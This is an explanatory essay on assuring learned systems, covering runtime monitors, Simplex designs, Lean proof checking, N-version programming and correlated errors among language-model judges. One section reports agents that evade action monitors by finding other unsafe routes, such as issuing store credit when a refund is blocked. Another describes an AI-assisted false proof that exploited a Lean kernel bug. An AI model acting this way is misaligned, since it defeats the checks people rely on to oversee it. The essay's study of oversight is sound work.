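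At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, but only 12 per cent of the patients flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had often recognised sepsis without the model, which flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Tuning the alert level, which Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model, would have changed the number of missed cases and false alarms but not the area under the curve of 0.63. The two sides also defined sepsis and its onset differently. This is a better objection and probably explains part of the gap, though a hospital cares about the patients it needs to treat, whichever definition the developer chose. The study covered only one hospital, so results elsewhere could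 have been better or worse.

In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Local training may well improve accuracy, but it gives each hospital a slightly different model, so a validation at one hospital is weaker evidence about the others.

### Authorised medical devices

The sepsis model reached hospitals without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. Authorised devices have had more scrutiny, but often little clinical testing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of 903 devices. About 56 per cent of the summaries reported a study of clinical performance, and 24 per cent stated that there had been none. Only 12 devices had a randomised trial. Manufacturers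 may have run some of the clinical studies themselves, so the share reporting outside validation of the kind Wong and colleagues carried out could be lower than 56 per cent. The summaries may also omit some studies.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) matched 950 authorised devices with recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. Around 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation. The most common reasons for recall included errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might have caught.

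The link is suggestive, but it doesn't show that missing validation caused the recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices and accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Their devices may be more widely used, which gives hospitals more chances to find faults, or investors may push the companies to release products early. A device with no recalls may be reliable, or it may be little used. Interpreting recall counts requires a measure of use, just as interpreting crash counts requires mileage, but no public source gives one for most medical devices.

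### Before anyone is exposed

Field data arrive only after people have faced the risk. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would be expected to die over the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock call for. A fleet ten times as dangerous would be detected much sooner, but still through deaths.

Operators reduce this risk by starting with few vehicles, easy streets and a human supervisor. A supervised record is weaker evidence about driverless operation, because someone has to judge what the car would have done if the supervisor had not taken over. In favour of early deployment, Waymo cites RAND modelling which found that releasing cars slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument holds only if there is reason to believe the cars are already slightly safer. At the start there is no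 operating record, so that reason has to come from proofs, tests and simulation.

### New conditions

A system's operating record may not apply in a new place, because the probability of failure depends on how often each input occurs. Moving the system to another city or hospital changes those frequencies, which can change the failure rate even if the software stays the same. Inputs can also change without a move. During the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of patients who triggered Epic's sepsis alert more than doubled across 24 American hospitals as the mix of patients changed, although the model was the same. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many of these patients were very ill, but hospitals could no longer use the earlier alert rate to estimate the workload.

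Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so its comparison doesn't measure how safely either its cars or human drivers perform in snow. Suppose the cars moved to a city where a tenth of all miles are snowy, kept their rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles the rest of the time, and faced the same human benchmark of 3.77. They would still beat human drivers on average unless their rate in snow exceeded about 32 per million miles, or 47 times their usual rate. The citywide average could look good for years even if the cars were dangerous whenever it snowed, so an operator would have to count the snowy miles separately. If the human crash rate in snow were also 3.77, showing that the cars were no worse would take about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash, all driven on roads shared with other people.

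## Checking outputs while the system runs

A runtime monitor checks each action the network proposes and allows or overrides it. The monitor is simpler than the network, and engineers can assure it by conventional means. It only has to deal with the system's current situation, whereas a proof about the network has to cover every input in a region, and an operating record becomes convincing only after long use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend designs of this kind in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* because they think nobody yet understands learned parts well enough to assure them directly.

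### The Simplex design

Lui Sha introduced the standard arrangement, known as Simplex, for control systems. A high-performance controller, here the network, outputs an action, and a monitor checks it against the current state of the system. If the action passes, a switching rule lets it through. Otherwise the rule switches control to a fallback, a simple controller that is safer but performs less well.

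Engineers don't have to prove anything about the network. Their proof concerns a set $R$ of recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe for as long as necessary. If $\text{Next}(s,a)$ contains every state that could follow when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$, the switching rule is

$$\text{allow } a \text{ only if } \text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq R.$$

A system that starts in $R$ stays there whatever the network proposes, because the allowed actions and the fallback both keep it in $R$. The safety certificates described earlier use the same reasoning, but they require a verifier to examine the network's behaviour in every state beforehand.

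Engineers must prove that $R$ contains no dangerous state and that the fallback never leads out of it. They must also prove that the monitor is sound, meaning that it never allows an action that could lead out of $R$, although it may reject safe ones. Finally, they must prove that the switch happens before the rejected action takes effect. These proofs hold only under stated conditions, such as working brakes or a limit on how fast an intruder turns.

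*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) makes similar assumptions and proves that its system always chooses an action that satisfies its safety constraints. The theorem covers one choice at a time, so an action can satisfy a constraint such as "hit nothing in the next second" and still leave a car going too fast to stop in time. For the guarantee to last, the constraints must also require that the fallback will still work after each action.

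### A monitor for the turn adviser

Suppose the aircraft and an intruder fly straight at each other, each at 400 feet per second, and the fallback is a strong right turn that lasts until the intruder has passed. At speed $v$ and turn rate $\omega$ (3 degrees, or 0.052 radians, per second), the turn moves the aircraft sideways in $t$ seconds by

$$\frac{v}{\omega}\,(1 - \cos \omega t).$$

A turning aircraft takes about 7 seconds to move 500 feet sideways, the separation Bak and Tran required, and in that time it gets about 5,500 feet closer to the intruder. With a small margin, the turn has to start while the intruder is at least 5,600 feet away.

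A monitor that checks once a second has to switch earlier still. The aircraft get 800 feet closer between checks, so the monitor must take over when they are less than 6,400 feet apart, unless the network is already making a suitable turn. If the network might turn the wrong way between checks, this threshold has to be larger.

A monitor that enforced only the strong-right rule, which begins at 400 feet, would act about six and a half seconds too late. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) describes a layer that corrects any output breaking one of the ten ACAS Xu rules. With this layer, all 36 networks tested satisfied the rules that applied to them. But each rule covers a single output, and the near-collisions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* developed over many outputs.

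#### False alarms and missing fallbacks

The 6,400-foot figure assumes that the intruder flies straight. If the intruder might turn, the monitor has to allow for every possible turn, so it will reject many actions that would have been safe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X is meant to replace, often gives false alerts that add to pilots' workload.

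In a car, braking hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. If a monitor makes ten checks a second and wrongly rejects one safe action in a million, it will intervene needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours, the monitor will intervene needlessly about 360 times for each necessary intervention. Engineers can make the monitor less cautious, but then it may switch to the fallback too late for it to work.

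Some systems have no good fallback. A train can usually stop and wait, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a railway crossing isn't safe. Detecting danger helps little if no available action avoids it. In some cases, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the plan for the system. An autonomous shuttle bus needs sophisticated learned perception if it shares its route with cars and pedestrians, but not if it runs on a separate track.

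#### Storing a network's known mistakes

The collision-avoidance networks allow a simpler check, because the original table gives the right advice for every point on its grid. Before flight, engineers can run the network on every grid point and list the correct advice for each point the network gets wrong. In flight, the system searches this list first and uses the network only if the list has no entry for the current point. The combination of network and list is called a safety net.

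Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built safety nets for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. In the best designs, the networks matched at least 97 per cent of the table's entries, and the lists corrected the rest. The turning system became almost a thousand times smaller, and the vertical system more than ten times smaller. A less accurate network needs a longer list, so its errors increase memory use but don't make the system less safe.

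However, the guarantee covers only the grid points, and real encounters fall between them. An earlier safety net used a verifier to compare the network with the table over continuous regions, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same altitude. Rounding each input to a grid point would also cover encounters between grid points, but it would make the inputs slightly inaccurate. In either case, the system reproduces any mistakes in the table.

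A network may be unnecessary. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compress the tables exactly in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* by storing them as linked yes-or-no decisions, which lets a computer check rules against the complete logic. If the exact version is small and fast enough for the aircraft, it is the better choice because there are no network errors to catch.

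### What the monitor has to see

In these examples, the monitor has the other aircraft's position. A monitor in a car needs the positions of pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, which it usually gets from another learned component.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a local model, which describes the system's current surroundings, from a domain model, which describes how things move and interact. Engineers can write much of a car's domain model by hand, since it includes the physics of braking and steering. The local model is harder to get right because it depends on a perception network, and if that network misses a pedestrian, a correct calculation of stopping distance won't help.

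A drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace avoids this problem. A conventional navigation system can determine the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded, because the monitor needs no learned part.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona on 18 March 2018 shows how perception can fail even after detecting an object. The test car's radar first detected the victim, who was walking a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the system used data from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to classify her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown at different times. Because these labels kept changing, the software never established her path. A monitor that relied on the same path predictions would not have detected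 that she was about to cross in front of the car. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the car combined its sensors particularly badly and that better methods now exist, but that nobody knows how to assure those methods either.

A simple radar with emergency braking needs no learned perception, but it reacts late and protects against only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections. Some harms involve no collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco obstructed emergency responders.

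### Eight ways to arrange the checks

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight designs. In the table, an action guard checks the network's proposed actions against a local model supplied by learned perception. A backup guard has its own conventional sensing and can be as simple as emergency braking.

| Design | Learned perception | Guards | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One system | None | No |
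| 2 | One system | Backup | Yes, within the backup's reach |
| 3 | One system | Action guard using the same local model | No |
| 4 | One system | Action guard and backup | Yes, through the backup |
| 5 | Two systems with separate local models | Action guard using the second model | No |
| 6 | Two systems that contribute to one local model | Action guard | Weakly |
| 7 | Two systems that contribute to one local model | Action guard and backup | Yes, through the backup |
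| 8 | Two systems that contribute to one local model | Action guard and several specialised backups | Yes, through the backups |

Strong assurance always comes from a backup that uses no machine learning. Learned layers that act before the backup make its crude interventions rarer. For example, the main system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would brake hard when the car got close, but a second learned system that treats the object just as an obstruction could change lanes earlier. Nuclear power stations use a similar sequence of defences, in which a limitation system acts before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary.

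This division of work also makes the evidence easier to collect. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without the backup intervening would show with 95 per cent confidence that the learned layers trigger the backup less than once per thousand hours. No feasible test could show that they cause fewer than one accident per billion hours.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest ways to rely less on any single perception system. Two systems can use different sensors, software or training data, though nobody can fully validate that they fail independently. The safety system can have a simpler task, such as drawing a generous box around every object without identifying it. A perception system can also use its local model to predict what the sensors should record next, and analyze the scene more closely when the error is large. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes, the system could infer that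 a white truck it failed to detect against the clouds is hiding the vehicle, and slow down or change lanes.

The eighth design chooses among backups, each suited to a narrow set of conditions that Bloomfield and Rushby call a micro-ODD. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while on a highway a backup using cameras and conventional software could detect hazards further ahead and slow the car earlier. This could make interventions gentler and false alarms rarer, but engineers must also assure the detector that selects the backup.

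These designs can plausibly provide strong assurance when a capable backup exists. City driving remains difficult because the most reliable backup would miss many hazards, and a more capable one would probably need machine learning.

### Letting the monitor use the network

Safety standards forbid a car's safety layer from relying on machine-learning outputs that nobody can verify. Bansal and colleagues studied whether limited exceptions to this rule could make the layer less disruptive without weakening its guarantee.

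They start from an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which a conventional lidar detector looks for obstacles that the network has missed. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ whenever

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the detector's settings. Suppose $k$ is 0.02 and $b$ is 0.3 metres. The detector is then sure to find an obstacle one metre high within 35 metres. The car in the earlier braking example, which travels at 20 metres per second, needs exactly 35 metres to stop, so this is its highest safe speed. For an obstacle half a metre high, guaranteed detection begins at 10 metres, and the safe speed drops to about 9 metres per second.

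Perception Simplex can only bring the car to a full stop, and it can't tell whether an obstacle is in the car's lane or beside it. Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the layers. One sends the safety layer's constraints back to the main planner, which can try to find a safe route before the safety layer brakes. The other gives the safety layer the network's estimate of the lane boundaries, so the car can ease off the throttle instead of braking for an obstacle in a neighbouring lane.

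The safety layer may use a learned output only if neither that output nor the obstacle detector feeds into the other. If the detector relied on an output that the safety layer also used, one fault could disable both. Lane estimates meet this condition, and Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails. If the lane estimate is also wrong, the new design may not brake for an obstacle when the older one would have. Bansal and colleagues accept this small extra risk in return for fewer needless stops.

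Tests of the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator ran each design ten times in each scenario. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's lane, the car collided every time with the network alone and stopped every time with either of the designs that had a safety layer. When the missed obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no design collided, but Perception Simplex finished only one of ten routes. Synergistic Simplex finished seven, in about 15 seconds each, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone. In a separate test of the replanning link in another simulator, the car completed 29 of 39 routes.

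Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence by themselves, since they are consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 26 per cent. The safety claim rests on the proof, which assumes working sensors, correct lane estimates and obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The proof could therefore apply to some highway driving, but not to a pedestrian who steps into the road. The runs do show that a monitor with better information can be much less disruptive.

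### Outputs that carry a proof

A monitor for a car has to observe the car's surroundings, but a checker for mathematics can work from the output alone. If an AI system supplies a proof with its theorem, the checker can examine every step without any information about how the system found the proof.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows from fixed logical rules. Checking a proof is therefore mechanical, even though finding one can take great ingenuity. Leaving the theorem unproved is always a safe fallback. If the kernel rejects a valid argument, someone only has to fill in a missing step.

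Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) shows that this kind of checking can work on a very large proof. It covers the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. No person could review that much code line by line, but Lean's kernel checked every logical step, so nobody has to trust the agents.

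Checking the proof mechanically also exposed errors in the published human arguments that experts had missed for decades. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used an alternative argument in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

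#### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because it exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers released a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. A separately written checker, nanoda, had also accepted the proof because Kumar used a version with an unrelated bug.

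Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught such an error after a proof assistant's kernel had missed it. De Moura draws a more favourable lesson, because the false proof relied on two different bugs and an up-to-date nanoda no longer had the second. The incident is a reason to use several up-to-date checkers, but not to treat them as infallible.

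De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now includes four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it accepts only logically consistent mathematics, provided standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the checker and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to.

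#### What the theorem says

Lean can't check whether a formal statement says what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n:\quad n \ge 3 \;\rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$ makes the statement false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no valid proof of it can exist. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because its proof will succeed.

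The statement that Axiom proved depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups known as sporadic groups. The Xena post reports that its author has met nobody who claims to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully, and it describes the proof as by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement's list of simple groups omits nothing, because an omission would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, since adding groups to the list makes it easier to prove that every simple group is on it.

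People also have to check which claim the formal proof supports. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the main theorem of the accompanying paper, although OpenAI never claimed it did. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that an AI system can also change an argument while translating it into Lean. A checked proof establishes the formal theorem but doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

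#### Models trained to prove their answers

Some researchers train models to justify every answer to a verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one version, the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues. The model answers, then responds to questions from a fixed, handwritten verifier, which accepts or rejects the answer.

For example, a model could output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The verifier can check that 53 divides both numbers. If the model also outputs the equation $212 - 159 = 53$, the verifier can check that no common divisor is larger, because every common divisor of two numbers also divides their difference. These checks don't depend on how the model found the answer.

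For every input, the verifier must be very unlikely to accept a wrong answer, whatever model it interacts with. The model's success in getting right answers accepted is averaged over questions from a stated source. If the model performs badly on unusual questions, users get fewer answers but are no more likely to accept wrong ones.

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that work of this kind relies on handwritten verifiers, so it helps only where someone can write one. People can write verifiers for many calculations, but so far not for recognizing pedestrians in photographs.

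### Agents that use tools

Language-model agents take actions such as changing a database record or making a payment, and a monitor can check each action before it happens. In their survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues judge this the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents. In one study of household agents, such checks reduced unsafe actions by about 65 per cent.

But stopping unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead to a safely completed task. Dantas and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the safe success rate:

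$$\frac{\text{tasks completed correctly without breaking a safety rule}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

In one study of agents that handled transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes after the monitor blocked them. For instance, an agent that can't issue a refund without approval might issue store credit instead. If a monitor has a 94 per cent chance of catching each unsafe action, independently of the others, and the agent attempts ten unsafe actions, there is a 46 per cent chance that at least one gets through.

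These agents lack much of what makes Simplex work. The monitor usually checks one action or a few steps ahead, without showing that a safe way to finish the task will remain. Stopping isn't always a safe fallback either, because an agent might stop after cancelling an order but before refunding the customer.

Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, argues that a specification should therefore set a minimum as well as a maximum:

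$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max}$$

$L_{\min}$ contains the behaviours the system must be able to produce, $L_{\text{system}}$ those it can produce, and $L_{\max}$ those it is allowed to produce. If the specification set only the upper limit, $L_{\max}$, a system that refused every task would satisfy it. Gopinath leaves the choice of limits to people and institutions, since a proof can show only that the system stays within the chosen limits.

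The figure of under 5 per cent comes from a single study, so other agents could do much better or worse. The underlying problem is probably more general, because checking actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a sequence of them. A monitor could check a complete plan before the agent starts, but agents often choose each action only after seeing the result of the last one. Dantas and colleagues rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the field's most important open problems.

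## How independent the checks are

A backup guard helps only if it detects the obstacle that the main network missed, and a second verifier helps only if it doesn't share the first one's bug. A coincident failure occurs when two supposedly separate parts fail on the same input. If each part fails once in 1,000 inputs, multiplying the rates gives one coincident failure in a million inputs. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one part's failure doesn't change the chance of the other's.

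### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

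Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each write a program for an anti-missile system that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Much of the work is geometry, such as deciding whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size. The students all used the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests.

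Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was only 0.07 per cent. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. When one program failed, another picked at random also failed about 1.8 per cent of the time, 26 times the average rate.

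Some programmers made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level. They warned that other programs might behave differently, and did not conclude that N-version programming is useless.

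#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on casual methods, too little testing and the small size of the programming problem. They thought a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment, only two of the 82 faults removed before acceptance were identical.

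In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults is the wrong test of independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which failures were not independent even though the development method was close to the critics' own and one of the critics took part. This is one side's account of the dispute, but the NASA experiment tested independence directly, and Knight and Leveson could find no such test in the critics' published work.

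In the 1986 experiment, voting reduced the average failure rate from about 700 inputs in a million for a single program to about 40 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed on about one. A seventeen-fold improvement would please an engineer who just wanted a better program, but a safety argument that assumed a 600-fold improvement would be badly wrong.

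The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a group of programs fails only if a majority give the same wrong answer, because the voter can detect any other disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. Who is right depends on whether the system can respond safely to a disagreement. Swedish railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, but an aircraft in flight often has no equivalent safe response.

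### Why separate versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why independence should be rare. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on input $x$, which measures how difficult that input is. If two programmers picked at random work without any contact, the chance that both their versions fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs gives

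$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}\big[\theta(x)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(\theta(x)\big).$$

Multiplying the two programs' failure rates gives the square of the average failure rate, but the probability that both fail on the same input also includes the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Any difference in difficulty therefore makes coincident failures more likely, even if the programmers have never met.

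Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails on 10 per cent of those and never elsewhere. Each version then fails once in 1,000 inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta] = 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = 0.01 \times 0.1^2 = 0.0001.$$

If the two versions failed independently, both would fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in 10,000. If one version has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 10 per cent chance of failing rather than 0.1 per cent. For the same reason, adding another version makes it only ten times less likely that they all fail, rather than a thousand times.

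Voting can even increase the failure rate. If three versions each fail independently on 60 per cent of the hardest inputs, a majority of them fails on 64.8 per cent of those inputs.

Testing can expose a large departure from independence, as it did in 1986, but it can't establish independence at the low failure rates aviation requires. If each of two channels fails in one hour out of 30,000, independence implies that both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. By the rule of three, 90,000 failure-free hours would support the claimed rate for each channel, but supporting the joint rate would take 2.7 billion. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify it either.

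#### The experiment again, with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. Each of 23 language models from several companies attempted the task in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 screening tests. When those 48 programs were run on a million inputs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

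Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle, many agents computed the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages, and often two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

A vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for N-version programming with agents, but one of the 48 programs accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program. The models may also have seen the specification in training, since it has been public for forty years.

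### Language models that share mistakes

Neural networks, like programs, fail more often on some inputs than on others, and they often share training data as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two language models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. For 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened on 60 per cent of the questions that both models got wrong, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the corresponding figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

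Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options tempt everyone. Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate the figures, since two models that both give the true answer then count as sharing an error. But for someone who relies on a second model to check the first, a shared mistake does the same damage whatever its cause.

Choosing models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers 2 percentage points more often than other pairs on the first leaderboard and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, so although they make fewer mistakes, those mistakes may be harder for another accurate model to catch.

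*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so when the vote was wrong, at least one model had the right answer about nine times in ten. A lawyer who checked the questions on which the models disagreed could therefore find most of the vote's mistakes, but would also check many questions the vote got right.

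Asking one model the same question repeatedly doesn't remove errors that it shares with other models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on estimating quantities. Random variation between runs of the same model was almost uncorrelated, so averaging the runs removes most of it. But the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 across models, or about 0.65 when measured with methods less sensitive to extreme values. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 per cent of the answer key, too few to explain the result.

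It may be possible to choose models whose errors differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected the groups of models that were most varied by one measure. Models within these groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often than models within equally capable groups, but the margin of error for the difference included zero.

### One model as judge of another

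Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the answer key.

To measure resemblance, they used the agreement between two models beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

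$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

In a simple version of $\kappa$ that records only whether each answer is right, two models that are each 90 per cent accurate would match on 82 per cent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

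Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after adjusting for their true accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model 67 per cent, even though the Llama model scored ten points higher than the small Qwen model on a multiple-choice version of the questions marked with an answer key. Barring models from judging their own answers is therefore not enough to make the judging fair.

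Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It also marks right answers as wrong on questions it gets wrong itself, so it underrates models better than itself.

A panel of judges has much the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, a panel of $k$ judges is worth roughly

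$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of questions, almost the same as its best member, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94. All nine agreed on 319 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those.

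The right answer here was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. The panel did better on other tasks but never clearly beat its best member.

#### Using a second network as a check

Suppose a model gets 5 per cent of questions wrong, and an equally accurate checker answers each question itself and flags any difference. If their errors were independent, at most 0.25 per cent of all answers would be wrong and unflagged. If the checker repeated half of the model's mistakes, 2.5 per cent would be. The checker's accuracy is the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure what share of the model's mistakes the checker catches, using questions whose correct answers were established without either model.

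The judges in these studies mostly had to know the answer themselves. A checker that can run a program, look up a statute or measure a distance has better prospects, because it may catch a mistake it would have made from memory. A proof checker doesn't even have to solve the problem.

### Separate sensors, data and methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both versions come from the same population of programmers. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the difficulties for methods A and B, then

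$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive when the same inputs are hard for both methods and negative when inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In the earlier example, if each method had a different 1 per cent of hard inputs, the two would never fail together. If half of the hard inputs were the same, they would fail together once in 20,000 inputs. Different methods can therefore fail together less often than independent ones would, but only if they differ in which inputs are hard.

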